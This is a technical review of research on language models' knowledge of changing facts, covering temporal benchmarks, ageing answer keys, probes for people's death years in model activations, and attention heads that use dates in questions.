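An answer key limited in this way is only as accurate as the cutoff date it uses. Developers don't always publish one, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) tries to estimate it from a model's knowledge of recent events. Even with a correct cutoff date, a model's score can be too high or too low, because the training text may contain little about the last few months before that date.

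### Unchanged facts as a control

A low score on questions about changed facts might only mean that the questions are hard. To check this, researchers also need a score on comparable questions whose answers have stayed the same.

In *EvoWiki*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. They call a fact stable if it stayed the same throughout, evolved if it existed at the start and later changed, and uncharted if it first appeared after January 2024. They then asked two small models single-step questions about people, without giving the models any documents to consult.

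| Share answered correctly | Stable | Evolved | Uncharted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.8% | 5.8% | 10.0% |

When outdated answers also count as correct, Llama's score on evolved facts rises from 7.0% to 24.6%, not far below its score on stable facts. Outdated answers therefore account for most of the gap between the two scores. Obscurity can't explain the gap, since the Wikipedia pages for the evolved facts had more than twice as many views on average as those for the stable facts. However, some of the changes came after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have learned them.

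The models answer about 10% of questions about uncharted facts correctly, which is odd because these facts are supposed to be new to them. Some of the correct answers are probably lucky guesses. Others may involve old facts that a volunteer added to Wikidata late, a problem that *TemporalWiki* describes.

For evolveQA, Nakshatri and colleagues made a control set from about 1,200 documents in the same three sources, after removing the topics that changed most. They tested 12 models: four from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, four from Llama 3 and 4, two from Gemma 3, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The table shows accuracy for four of these models when they had to write the answer themselves.

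| Changed facts / static facts | AWS | Azure | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30% / 55% | 29% / 50% | 51% / 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (v2) | 27% / 46% | 23% / 50% | 38% / 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% / 36% | 23% / 37% | 33% / 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% / 20% | 18% / 17% | 27% / 46% |

Nakshatri and colleagues summarise the drop as 6 to 31 percentage points. That range fits the AWS and outbreak questions. On the Azure questions, Llama 3.1 8B did no worse on changed facts than on static ones, but its accuracy on the static ones was already so low that it could hardly drop. Across the models, 23% to 54% of answers were outdated, and outdated answers were more common than completely wrong ones.

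The control isn't perfect, because the changed and static questions are about different details. A number that Amazon revises every year may be harder to remember than a product's purpose, even for someone who has read only one version. Some of the changes also only add to what was true before. If a search service gains another way of reading user data, the old answer is incomplete but not false. When Nakshatri and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice questions that included an outdated answer among the wrong options, some models did considerably worse. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by about 15% on the AWS and outbreak questions.

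### Keeping the answer and changing the date

Ammar Khodja, Bechet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, use a different kind of test, which doesn't require the model to write anything. Their dataset, TimeStress, has 2,003 popular facts from Wikidata, all with a start and an end in the past, and about 521,000 statements made from them. Each statement is a dated question followed by its answer. The researchers keep the answer the same, change the date, and check which date makes the answer more probable. For Barack Obama's presidency, a model wins a comparison if

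A question-answering test can measure whether a language model links a fact to the right time by asking the same question about different years and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to one answer. For example, the model should assign "Barack Obama" a higher probability as the answer to "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than to "In 1998, who was the president of the USA?", because Obama was president in 2011 but not in 1998.

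A date is correct if it falls entirely within the period when the fact was true, and incorrect if it falls entirely outside. Years only partly within that period, such as 2009 and 2017 for Obama's presidency, count as neither. Dates can be years, months or single days, and each comparison uses two dates of the same precision. Some incorrect dates are impossible, such as June 1989 for Jimmy Butler playing basketball for the Chicago Bulls, which is three months before he was born.

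The 18 models tested came from the Mistral, OpenELM, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families and had up to 70 billion weights. The top five won between 72% and 83% of their comparisons, but the best model separated all the correct dates from all the incorrect ones for only 11% of the facts. In an earlier draft, Ammar Khodja and colleagues reported this figure as 6% and described the models' errors in more detail.

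The 11% reflects a very strict standard as well as weak knowledge, which makes those two results easier to reconcile. A fact has on average 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, spread over the three levels of precision. If each correct date is compared with every incorrect date of the same precision, the model has to get all of about 270 comparisons right. Even a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each comparison right would do this for only about 7% of facts (0.99²⁷⁰ ≈ 0.07).

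Even for facts that a model seems to have learned well, many of its errors are too large to come from slight imprecision about when the fact began and ended. Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts for which a model ranked the dates correctly in at least 95% of comparisons. They measured how far each date wrongly ranked higher was from the middle of the validity interval, in multiples of the interval's length. Of these errors, 28% were more than one full length from the middle, and 9% were at least three lengths away. For Obama's eight-year presidency, three lengths is 24 years, so ranking 1985 above 2011 would be an error of this size.

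The models were also inconsistent between levels of date precision, such as years and months. When one of the five most robust models ranked every date correctly at one level, it failed at another level 38% of the time, even though a month can be correct only if its year is also correct.

TimeStress measures sensitivity to the date, not accuracy. A model could raise the probability of "Barack Obama" from 1% for 1998 to 10% for 2011 and still name someone else for both years. Researchers have to have the model generate an answer to find out which name it would give.

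EvolveBench tests 15 models on their knowledge of changing facts. Some of its questions have no answer, such as who was president of the United States in 1712 or who will be in 2050, and the model should reply "Unknown" to these. The scores are the percentage of replies that exactly match the answer key, averaged over three wordings.

| Question | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Phi-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
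| Explicit date | 80 | 73 | 64 | 58 |
| Date implied by another event | 75 | 71 | 50 | 48 |
| Date before the first holder | 98 | 77 | 22 | 62 |
| Date in 2050 | 99 | 79 | 96 | 2 |

All four models do worse when the date is implied, but the scores don't show why. The question about Kobe Bryant requires knowing both when Bush was president and where Bryant played, and a model could fail on either. The last two rows suggest that refusing to answer about the past and refusing to answer about the future are partly separate skills. Phi-4 nearly always refused to answer about 2050 but seldom about dates before an office existed, and Llama 3 8B did the reverse.

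Scores also depend heavily on which facts a test includes. Zhu and colleagues report average scores across the models of 80 for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for other organisations. They suspect that public sources such as Wikipedia have few precise dates for changes of staff or transfers between clubs. A test made up mostly of questions about presidents and prime ministers will therefore overstate how well models know changing facts in general.

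Tests of this kind were not easy for the newest models with published scores. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called TIDE, built from 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. An amendment to a customs rule usually specifies what it replaces and when it takes effect, and the old rule stays correct for the period it covered. Some of TIDE's 3,050 questions give a starting date and an offset, such as "three years later", so the model has to work out the date before it can choose the rule.

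For most of the written answers, a panel of three models judges the dates and the meaning, and a fixed formula converts their verdicts into a score. If the right answer contains one date, a reply scores 1 when both the date and the meaning are right and 0.5 when only the date is right. A reply with the wrong date scores 0 even if everything else is right, which prevents a correct duty rate from earning credit when it is attached to the wrong year.

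Sobhani and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and six models with downloadable weights, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also one of the three judges. The models answered from stored knowledge, with the relevant documents supplied, and with documents found by search. The best average across the eight task types was 68.5%. The best result on questions with an implied date was 59.7%, and when the prompt contained a version of the rule that didn't apply, no model detected this more than 26.7% of the time. Some of the difficulty comes from the documents rather than from time, since they mix Bangla and English, often contain tariff tables, and mostly give dates in two calendars. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may be out of date.

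### Answer keys that go out of date

Most general tests of factual accuracy have a fixed answer key and no dates. SelfAware, a set of questions released in 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country. The answer is now India, so a model that replies "India" loses a mark.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often this happens in five popular tests. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and searched the web for the answers that were current in July 2025. For each question they then had the key's answer *y*, the current answer *y\** and the model's answer *ŷ*, from which they calculated three measures:

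- The dataset drift score is the share of questions with *y* ≠ *y\**, so that the key is outdated.
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share with *ŷ* = *y\** and *ŷ* ≠ *y*, so that the model loses a mark for a current answer.
- The temporal alignment gap is the share with *ŷ* = *y\** minus the share with *ŷ* = *y*. It is positive when the model agrees with the world more often than with the key.

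Counting only questions whose answers can change, the drift score ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. The misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24% across eight models. GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model among them, had one of the highest rates on every test, at 17% to 24%. The alignment gap was positive in 70% of cases. Models that give more current answers lose more marks when graded with an outdated answer key, so comparisons between older and newer models understate how much the newer ones have improved.

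The exact figures are uncertain. When people checked a sample of the "current" answers, about one in ten didn't match the evidence that the search had found, and each such error can make a correct answer in the key look outdated. BoolQ's 64% drift is particularly surprising because its questions have yes-or-no answers, so that figure would mean nearly two thirds of them had flipped since 2019. Drift also doesn't follow a test's age very closely, as TriviaQA from 2017 and TruthfulQA from 2022 both show 37%.

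BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and the passages are as old as the answer key. Jiang and colleagues report that the alignment gap for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 2.7 points to −12.2 when the model was given the passage. Reading the passage therefore made the model agree with the old key more often.

Test makers can keep an answer key from going out of date by retrieving the answers again for each round of testing, as DyKnow does, or by putting a date in the question. The answer to "Which country had the largest population in 2020?" will always be "China".

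### A missing fact or an unused one

Tests mark an answer "outdated" whether the model never stored the newer fact or stored it but didn't use it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* counts cases of the second kind. The first problem calls for more recent training text, and the second calls for a way to get the model to use what it has stored.

One way to check whether a model has stored a fact it fails to recall is to include the correct answer in a list of choices. Nakshatri and colleagues converted each evolveQA question to multiple choice. The models' accuracy on changed facts was 12% to 51% when they wrote their own answers and 53% to 76% when they chose from a list. When a model had written an outdated answer, it picked the current one from the list in 32% of cases for disease outbreaks, 41% for Azure and 45% for AWS. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the newer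 fact but had trouble recalling it.

This is probably true of some facts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Guessing among four options would give the right answer 25% of the time, so it could account for most of the 32%. Multiple choice also raised accuracy on the AWS questions by an average of 43 points for changed facts and 38 for static ones, so most of that improvement is unrelated to change. The difference was larger for disease outbreaks, at 35 points for changed facts and 22 for static ones, but the models already did much better on the static questions, which left less room to improve.

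In DyKnow, the basic version of Llama-3 8B was correct on 57% of facts, and the version trained to follow instructions was correct on 76%. Instruction training is mainly meant to change how a model responds, so the basic version had probably stored many of the facts it got wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because Mousavi and colleagues also told the instruction-trained models to answer with the name only, and the extra training data may have contained some newer facts.

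A model can mention that a fact may have changed without reflecting this in its answer. In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) introduce WikiRecentChanges, a set of stable and recently changed Wikidata facts. They gave models text that conflicted with the models' stored knowledge. The models often remarked that a fact might have changed when it had, and almost never when it hadn't, but this rarely affected their final answers. Prompting them to consider whether the fact could change made them mention change more often but did not make them more accurate. Smaller models rarely detected the conflict, whereas larger ones detected it but failed to act on it, a difference that scoring only the final answers would miss.

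Rewording a question or offering a list of answers can show that a model has stored a fact, if the model then answers correctly more often than it would by guessing. A model that still fails may have stored the fact anyway, because another wording might have worked.

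## Whether models encode that a person is dead, and since when

Death is the simplest state change to test because it is permanent and usually well dated. To judge whether Marilyn Monroe was alive in 1970, a model has to recognise the year in the question, recall the year of her death (1962) and compare the two. A person born in year *B* who died in year *D* counts as alive in year *Y* if *B* ≤ *Y* < *D*, ignoring the months they lived in year *D*.

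A model could answer many questions about death correctly without any of these steps. Text about Monroe probably uses more past tense and mentions more anniversaries than text about a living actor. A model that had learned only this difference could correctly answer "Is Marilyn Monroe dead?", but it would not distinguish 1955, when she was alive, from 1970, when she was dead.

### Role-playing dead people

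Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, told four chat models to play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, including Marie Curie and Bob Marley. They then asked who was US president in each year from 30 years before the character's death to 30 years after it. They also asked for presidents by number, such as the 46th. They reasoned that a character should answer questions about the years before the death and decline those about later years. Another model classified the replies and agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time.

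Without a role to play, the models named the president correctly every time. In role, they rarely declined to answer questions about the years after the character's death. Llama-3.1-8B declined 18.7% of these questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma-2-9b and GPT-4.1-nano almost always answered. In about 60% of the replies where Llama declined, it still named a president. One reply in the role of Marie Curie began with "I don't know", then described consulting her husband Pierre, who died in 1906, 28 years before she did, and gave Joe Biden as the answer.

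These rates are weak evidence about whether the models had stored the deaths. The prompt told them to "only output the answer to the questions", which discourages them from declining to answer. Some users would also want a Monroe character who can discuss current politics, and Bai and colleagues leave open which behaviour is better. Including a date in the role may also affect the answers. *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports that a model playing Darwin in 1882 denies all knowledge of DNA.

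The timing of the refusals is more informative. If a model compared the year in the question with a stored death year, its refusal rate should jump from 0% to 100% at the death. For Llama and Claude, it rose gradually over the surrounding years. Bai and colleagues interpret a gradual rise as a sign that the model has no clear boundary, whereas a sharp jump in the wrong place would mean it had a boundary with the wrong date. But their curves average over 100 characters. The average would also rise gradually if the model had a sharp boundary for each character but placed some too early and others too late. Distinguishing the two explanations would require separate curves for each character.

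Bai and colleagues then tried to fix this with a longer prompt, in which they gave the character's death year and told the model to check it against the year of the event and decline if the event came later.

| Model | Declined after death, original prompt | Change with the longer prompt | Change in accuracy when it did answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7% | +75.5 points | −6.5 points |
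| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | +88.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9b | under 3% | +66.1 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | under 3% | +87.4 points | −13.7 points |

So the models can compare two years when a prompt supplies both and asks for the comparison. The longer prompt added both a fact and an instruction, and the experiment has no version with the instruction alone, so it is harder to tell what the models had been missing. Since Llama could usually give the character's death year when asked, I expect the instruction explains much of the improvement.

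Role play also made the models less accurate about presidents, by about eight points for every model except Claude. The same happened with six living celebrities, so death is not the cause. Bai and colleagues attribute the loss to a shift in how the model represents time. They trained a probe to read the year a question was about. Its typical error for Llama rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years during role play, although it still put the years in nearly the right order. This explanation works less well for their second test, on the release dates of artworks. Llama's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 85.0% to 38.6%, while the probe's error rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years.

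### Reading life status from Llama's vectors

Bai and colleagues collected the names of 1,000 dead and 1,000 living people and trained linear probes to predict whether a person was dead from the model's vector at the last token of a short prompt. When the prompt was "Tell me something about" followed by the name, a probe on Llama classified nearly 100% of new names correctly. When the prompt was "You are" followed by the name, accuracy levelled off at about 85%. The first prompt also gave higher accuracy on Gemma, but the gap was smaller.

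Direct questions gave similar results for Llama.

| Question | Without a role | In role |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or alive? | 100% | 88.9% |
| Year of death? | about 91% | 84% |

Bai and colleagues interpret the drop during role-play as a weaker representation of death. At least for the first question, though, a model playing Monroe may answer "alive" because it is playing the role well. The prompt does not specify whether the character is speaking before or after her death.

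Their other experiment comes closer to testing whether a model encodes that a person was dead in a given year. For each distance *i* from 1 to 30 years, they wrote prompts that placed a person *i* years before or after their death, such as "Tell me something about" Monroe in 1952 or in 1972. They trained a separate probe for each distance to distinguish "before" from "after". The probes did worse the closer the year was to the death, with or without role play.

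Some simple arithmetic helps to interpret this. Suppose the vector contains the difference *Y* − *D*, but with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is *s* years. A probe that uses the sign of the difference is then right with probability

Φ(*i*/*s*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *s* is 10 years, the probe is right 54% of the time at a distance of one year, 84% at ten years and 99.9% at thirty. Accuracy that fades near the death is therefore what a roughly stored date would produce. It supports the claim that Llama's vectors hold no *precise* death year, and it leaves open whether they hold an approximate one.

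Even if a linear probe succeeds at long distances, the model may never compare *Y* and *D*. If the vector encodes the two along different directions, the probe can do the subtraction itself.

Bai and colleagues suspect that the model fails to recall the death year, because the prompt already contains the other year. But Llama gave the right death year about 91% of the time when asked for it. When a prompt requests "something about" Monroe in 1972, the model has little need to retrieve her death date by the last token, let alone compare it with 1972. The date may be stored in the weights and appear in the vectors only when a question requires it.

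The dataset was also small. Only 233 of the dead people had died early enough to use, which gave 466 prompts for each distance, a fifth of them held back for testing. Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so a probe has far more weights to fit than training examples. That could lower accuracy at every distance, but it would not by itself make accuracy depend on distance.

### How much a person's era gives away

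Bai and colleagues' probe scored nearly 100% at distinguishing dead people from living ones, but they don't describe matching the two groups by birth year, occupation or fame, so the probe may have been detecting the era people lived in.

The year-by-year test needed people who had died at least 30 years before the models' training cutoffs. Of the 1,000 dead people, 767 did not qualify, so most of them presumably died in recent decades, and the dead and living groups probably didn't come from different centuries. But dead people still tend to have been born earlier than living people. In an invented example, the birth years of the dead centre on 1925 and those of the living on 1965, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. A rule that labelled everyone born before 1945 as dead would then be right 91% of the time, with no information about any death. A gap of 60 years instead of 40 would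 raise the figure to 98%.

If the dead and the living were matched by birth year, a probe that detected only the era would score 50%. Researchers could also choose people who died shortly before the training cutoff, since most of the text about them was written while they were alive.

### Dates of death in static word vectors

In earlier work, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's vectors for the names of historical figures and predicted the year of death with an *R*² of 0.79 to 0.84, as Barenholtz (2026) recounts in *World Properties without World Models*. *R*² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics.

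Barenholtz reran the analysis with static word embeddings, an older and much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each person by averaging the vectors of the words in their name. No network processes the name, so whatever a probe can read from the average comes from word associations alone.

| Source of the vector | *R*² for year of death | Median error | Correlation within a century | *R*² when a whole period is left out of training |
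|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.50 | 175 years | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 133 years | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 95 years | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Word associations thus account for much of the result, and Llama-2 improves on them mainly by placing more people in the right century. *R*² can be high despite a median error of 95 years because the deaths span nearly 2,800 years. Predictions based only on each person's correct century would have an *R*² of almost exactly 1. When Barenholtz removed the part of the models' vectors that a linear map could predict from the century, *R*² dropped to about zero.

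He also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each of which represents one identified person rather than the words in a name. On the people they covered, these reached 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2. The comparison favours the static vectors because Llama-2 had to identify each person from the name alone. The static vectors also come from Wikipedia, where many of the words and links around a person refer to that person's contemporaries.

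The hardest test was to leave whole periods out of the probe's training data. When everyone who died after 1814 was left out, the Llama-2 probe's estimates of their death years were off by a median of 337 years. A probe that had found a true timeline should also work for dates outside its training data. Llama-2 and Pythia still did somewhat better on left-out periods than the static vectors, whose *R*² was negative, so the two models' vectors may contain some order that fixed associations lack.

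These results don't show that language models have no stored death dates. Barenholtz says explicitly that the comparison can't settle whether a model represents the world in some richer way, and his largest model, Llama-2-7B, is small and old. The data include only people with a known year of death, so they can't be used to test whether a model encodes that someone is alive or dead. The control does undermine using a probe's ability to read the century of death as evidence that the model has stored when the person died. An error of 95 years is too large to determine whether Monroe was alive in 1970.

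Results on more recent dates are better, though still coarse. Bai and colleagues found that a probe for the release dates of artworks from 1950 to 2019 ranked the works well overall, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation within five-year windows was only between −0.11 and 0.31. Most of this gap is expected if the probe's typical error is about seven years, since works released within five years of each other would then come out in nearly random order.

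### Models trained before and after a death

Comparing a model that could have learned of a death with one that could not is a cleaner way to test whether models store that fact. Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* using ChronoGPT, a family of models with strict training cutoffs. They wanted to know whether a model's knowledge of later events leaks into its representation of older text, which would undermine some uses of models in social science.

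One experiment used the 2007 and 2014 versions of Wikipedia biographies of people who were then alive and have since died. Models with cutoffs at the end of 2007, 2014 and 2024 processed the same text, and a linear probe was trained on each model's representations to predict the year of death. The biographies don't mention their subjects' deaths, so if predictions were better with the 2024 model than with the 2007 model, the improvement would have to come from the weights.

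| Biographies from | Model's cutoff | Rank correlation with death year | AUROC, later versus earlier deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 (76 people) | 2007 | −0.39 | 0.56 |
| 2007 | 2014 | −0.24 | 0.68 |
| 2007 | 2024 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| 2014 (184 people) | 2014 | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| 2014 | 2024 | −0.07 | 0.42 |

No correlation was positive, even for models trained after the deaths. The AUROC rose with the training cutoff for the 2007 biographies, as it would if the models had stored the deaths, but fell for the larger 2014 group. With 76 people, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.07 or more, so the rise could easily be chance.

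However, the test had little power to detect whether a model had stored the fact that a person was dead. Murugaboopathy and colleagues averaged the vectors of only the first 16 tokens of each biography. In these models, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so the probe had no information from the rest of the biography. Some biographies open with formatting code, which may have used up some of the 16 tokens before the person's name appeared.

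In their control experiment, the probe recovered the death year almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, when they wrote it at the start of the biography. When they wrote it at the end, the probe scored the same as with no year at all, because the year came too late to change the first 16 vectors. Since the probe missed a date printed in the text, it could well miss one stored in the weights. The probe's average error was only about 1.5 years, so the deaths must have fallen close together, and the task required much finer distinctions than telling centuries apart.

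In a second experiment, they trained two versions of a small model, Pythia-70M, on texts that differed in a single record, which gave a fictional person's year of death as 2031 in one version and 2041 in the other. They then made thousands of copies with random noise added to the trained weights and gave each copy a biography that mentioned neither year. At the lowest noise level, a probe identified which year had been in the copy's training text 92.8% of the time.

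The probe still identified the year 90.7% of the time when the text was an unrelated biography. The extra record had shifted the model's vectors in general, and the probe detected that shift. Almost none of its success depended on a link between the year and the person who had died, so it is little evidence that the model stored a death date.

### Whether changing the vector changes the date

Intervening on a vector tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds there. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for directions in Llama-2-13B's activations that predict a person's birth year, then shifted the activations along them and asked the model for the birth year again. Without any shift, the model correctly answered that Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they shifted the activations further along one direction,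 the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012. Shifting them the opposite way lowered the answer to 1880.

The control was rough, with answers often staying the same over several steps and then jumping by decades. Along the strongest direction, one backward push produced 1619. Still, larger pushes generally gave later years, which is hard to explain if the model doesn't use the direction. The Popper example concerns only birth year, but death year was also among the six properties studied, and a probe could predict the model's stated death years with an *R*² of at least 0.79.

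A probe can also predict well from a direction the model doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed this with people born in the twentieth century. They gave Llama-2-7B the words "[name] was born in 19" and read the decade from its probabilities for the next digit. Then they replaced the vector's value along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in another decade.

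With an ordinary least-squares probe, which had the smallest prediction error on its training data, the swap had no effect, and the decade the model gave was still about 37 years from the other person's, the same as with no intervention. A ridge probe, which penalises large weights, reduced the gap to about 27 years, and a direction trained specifically to change the answer reduced it to 25.

The formula for the probe's weights explains the difference. Along each independent direction of variation in the vectors, the weight is

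*w* = cov / (var + λ/*n*),

where cov is the covariance between the vector's position along that direction and the birth year, var is how much the position varies, *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. An ordinary probe has λ = 0. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has a small covariance with birth year by chance. If the vectors hardly vary along it, dividing by a tiny variance turns this chance covariance into a large weight. The penalty stops the denominator from getting that small.

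The derivation covers probes for numbers, such as years, but not yes-or-no probes like the one for dead versus alive. The warning still applies to that probe, because Bai and colleagues read life status from the vectors without changing it. The birth-year experiments make it plausible that models use a rough direction for dates, but they don't show that a model uses a death date to select "is" or "was", or to determine whether a character could know something.

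### A historical figure or a dated death

Knowing that someone is dead, without knowing since when, is often enough to answer questions about the present. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes a competition system that relied on this. It had to name the city where a person died, or return nothing if the person was alive, as about 40% were. Before asking for a city, the system had a base model, Gemma 3 27B, complete a sentence of the form "As of 1 July 2026, [name] is" 16 times. If all 16 completions were "alive", it returned no city. Khalil and Mourad reasoned that text mentions whether someone is dead far more often than where they died.

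Gemma 3 came out in 2025, so its stored knowledge could only support the outdated answer "alive" for anyone who died in the spring of 2026, and the date in that sentence could not supply the missing fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues also found that the facts a model recalls are not a good guide to the present date.

A model needs a person's death year to answer whether they were alive in a given past year. An intervention could test whether it relies on that year or on a general label of "dead" or "alive". Researchers would take a direction that separates the dead from the living, shift Monroe's vector along it towards "alive" and, separately, towards "dead", and ask each time whether she was alive in 1955 and in 1970. If the direction carries only a general label, the shift towards "dead" should also make the model deny that she was alive in 1955. If it carries a date, the model should keep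 answering that she was alive in 1955 until the shift moves her death before that year.

Marie Curie died in July 1934, six months before Elvis Presley was born, so they could not have met. A model that encodes only that both are dead and roughly when they lived could not work this out, because it would need the year Curie died. Llama-3.1-8B can usually state a famous person's year of death when asked, but the probes have not yet shown that it uses that year when the question is about something else.

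## How a date in the question selects the right answer

The prompts "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" differ only in the year. If a model completes the first with "Real Madrid" and the second with "Juventus", the year must have influenced the vector at the last token, "for", from which the model produces its answer. Researchers have traced much of that influence by blocking or replacing vectors inside models. They started from an older account of factual recall that did not include time.

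### Recalling a fact without a date

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right continuation was "Apple". It used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and about 1,200 that GPT-J completed correctly, and found that the models recalled the answer in three steps.

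1. The subject's vector gathers attributes. In the early layers, MLPs add information to the vector at the subject's last token ("Music"). Geva and colleagues checked what such a vector held by converting it straight into word probabilities, as if it had come from the final layer. For Joe Montana, the top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Across subjects, nearly half of the top 50 words were ones that Wikipedia uses in passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
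2. The relation reaches the last position. The vector at "by" takes in information from "is owned".
3. Attention extracts the answer. Heads in the upper layers copy information from the subject's vector to the last position. In GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top word for 68.2% of prompts. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's vector, so these heads do more than pass on its top word.

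Geva and colleagues found the order of the last two steps using attention knockout. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies more from tokens with higher weights. They set the weights between two positions to zero and measured how much less likely the right answer became. Information can avoid a block in one layer by moving in an earlier layer, so they blocked several neighbouring layers together. Blocking the last position from the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking it from the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, but in later layers.

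The details vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found several separate mechanisms that each push towards the right answer. These mechanisms are unreliable alone but work well when added together.

None of these steps involves time. For "Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the subject's vector might include information about all his clubs, and the relation would rule out his birthplace and sponsors. Real Madrid, Juventus and Manchester United would all remain, since he played for each of them.

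Models can have several right answers active at once. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked two models to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, MLPs at the last position raised the scores of all three answers, and late layers then lowered the scores of those already listed. In a dated question, the year has to determine which answers to suppress, as the earlier answers do in a list.

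### Temporal heads

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that handle the year. They used circuit analysis, which treats a model as a network with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. An edge *e* matters for a fact in year *T* if removing it makes the right answer less likely:

S(*e*, *T*) = log *p*(answer for *T*) − log *p*(answer for *T*, with *e* removed).

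Researchers built circuits for 1999, 2004 and 2009 from facts about footballers' clubs, presidents, chief executives and defence budgets. They ranked the edges with a gradient-based method and kept those that scored above 0.1. For comparison, they also built circuits for facts that don't change, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit.

A few heads, which Park and colleagues call temporal heads, appeared in almost every dated circuit and in none of the others. Llama 2 7B had two, a15.h0 (layer 15, head 0) and a18.h3. Qwen1.5-7B and Phi-3-mini had one each. Park and colleagues then disabled these heads by setting their output to zero.

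| Scores before → after disabling | Dated facts | Unchanging facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The score for dated facts is the percentage probability the model gives the right answer when it chooses only among the answers for all the years in the period. For South Korea's president in 2004, the alternatives are the other presidents between 1999 and 2009. Disabling the heads moved probability to those other presidents, most of all around the years when the president changed.

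The pattern is clear, but the effects are small and uneven. Without its temporal heads, Llama 2's score fell from 80.7 to 75.6 for presidents and from 27.5 to 21.3 for chief executives, so it still mostly named the right president. Phi-3-mini's large drop comes almost entirely from defence budgets, where its score fell from 73.7 to 11.5. Without that category, its average would have fallen only from 29.1 to 28.4. Some categories could hardly show an effect because scores were already near chance. Llama 2 scored 10.4 on countries' yearly GDP, where guessing among eleven years' figures would give about 9.

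Park and colleagues also don't report disabling randomly chosen heads for comparison. The results for unchanging facts show that disabling these two heads does little general damage, but they don't show whether disabling two others would have impaired recall of dated facts just as much.

Replacing "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" tests whether the heads respond to time or just to digits. The same heads still appeared in the circuits after this change, though more weakly and sometimes below the usual threshold. They did not appear for unchanging facts that involve numbers, such as how many sides a triangle has. These results support calling the heads "temporal", but they don't show that the heads are as important when the date is implied as when it is stated.

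Park and colleagues also tried to change answers through the heads. They took a head's output at the year in prompts that the model answered correctly, such as one about South Korea's president in 2009. They multiplied this output by 1, 3 or 6 and added it at the year in a prompt that the model got wrong. For Russia's president in 2009, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to the correct one, Dmitry Medvedev. When they tried this with every head in Llama 2, a18.h3 corrected the most answers, which is better evidence for its role than the ablation scores. The method also worked in Qwen1.5 but had almost no effect in Phi-3-mini. Park and colleagues suggest that a model with only 3.8 billion parameters may need a more elaborate intervention.

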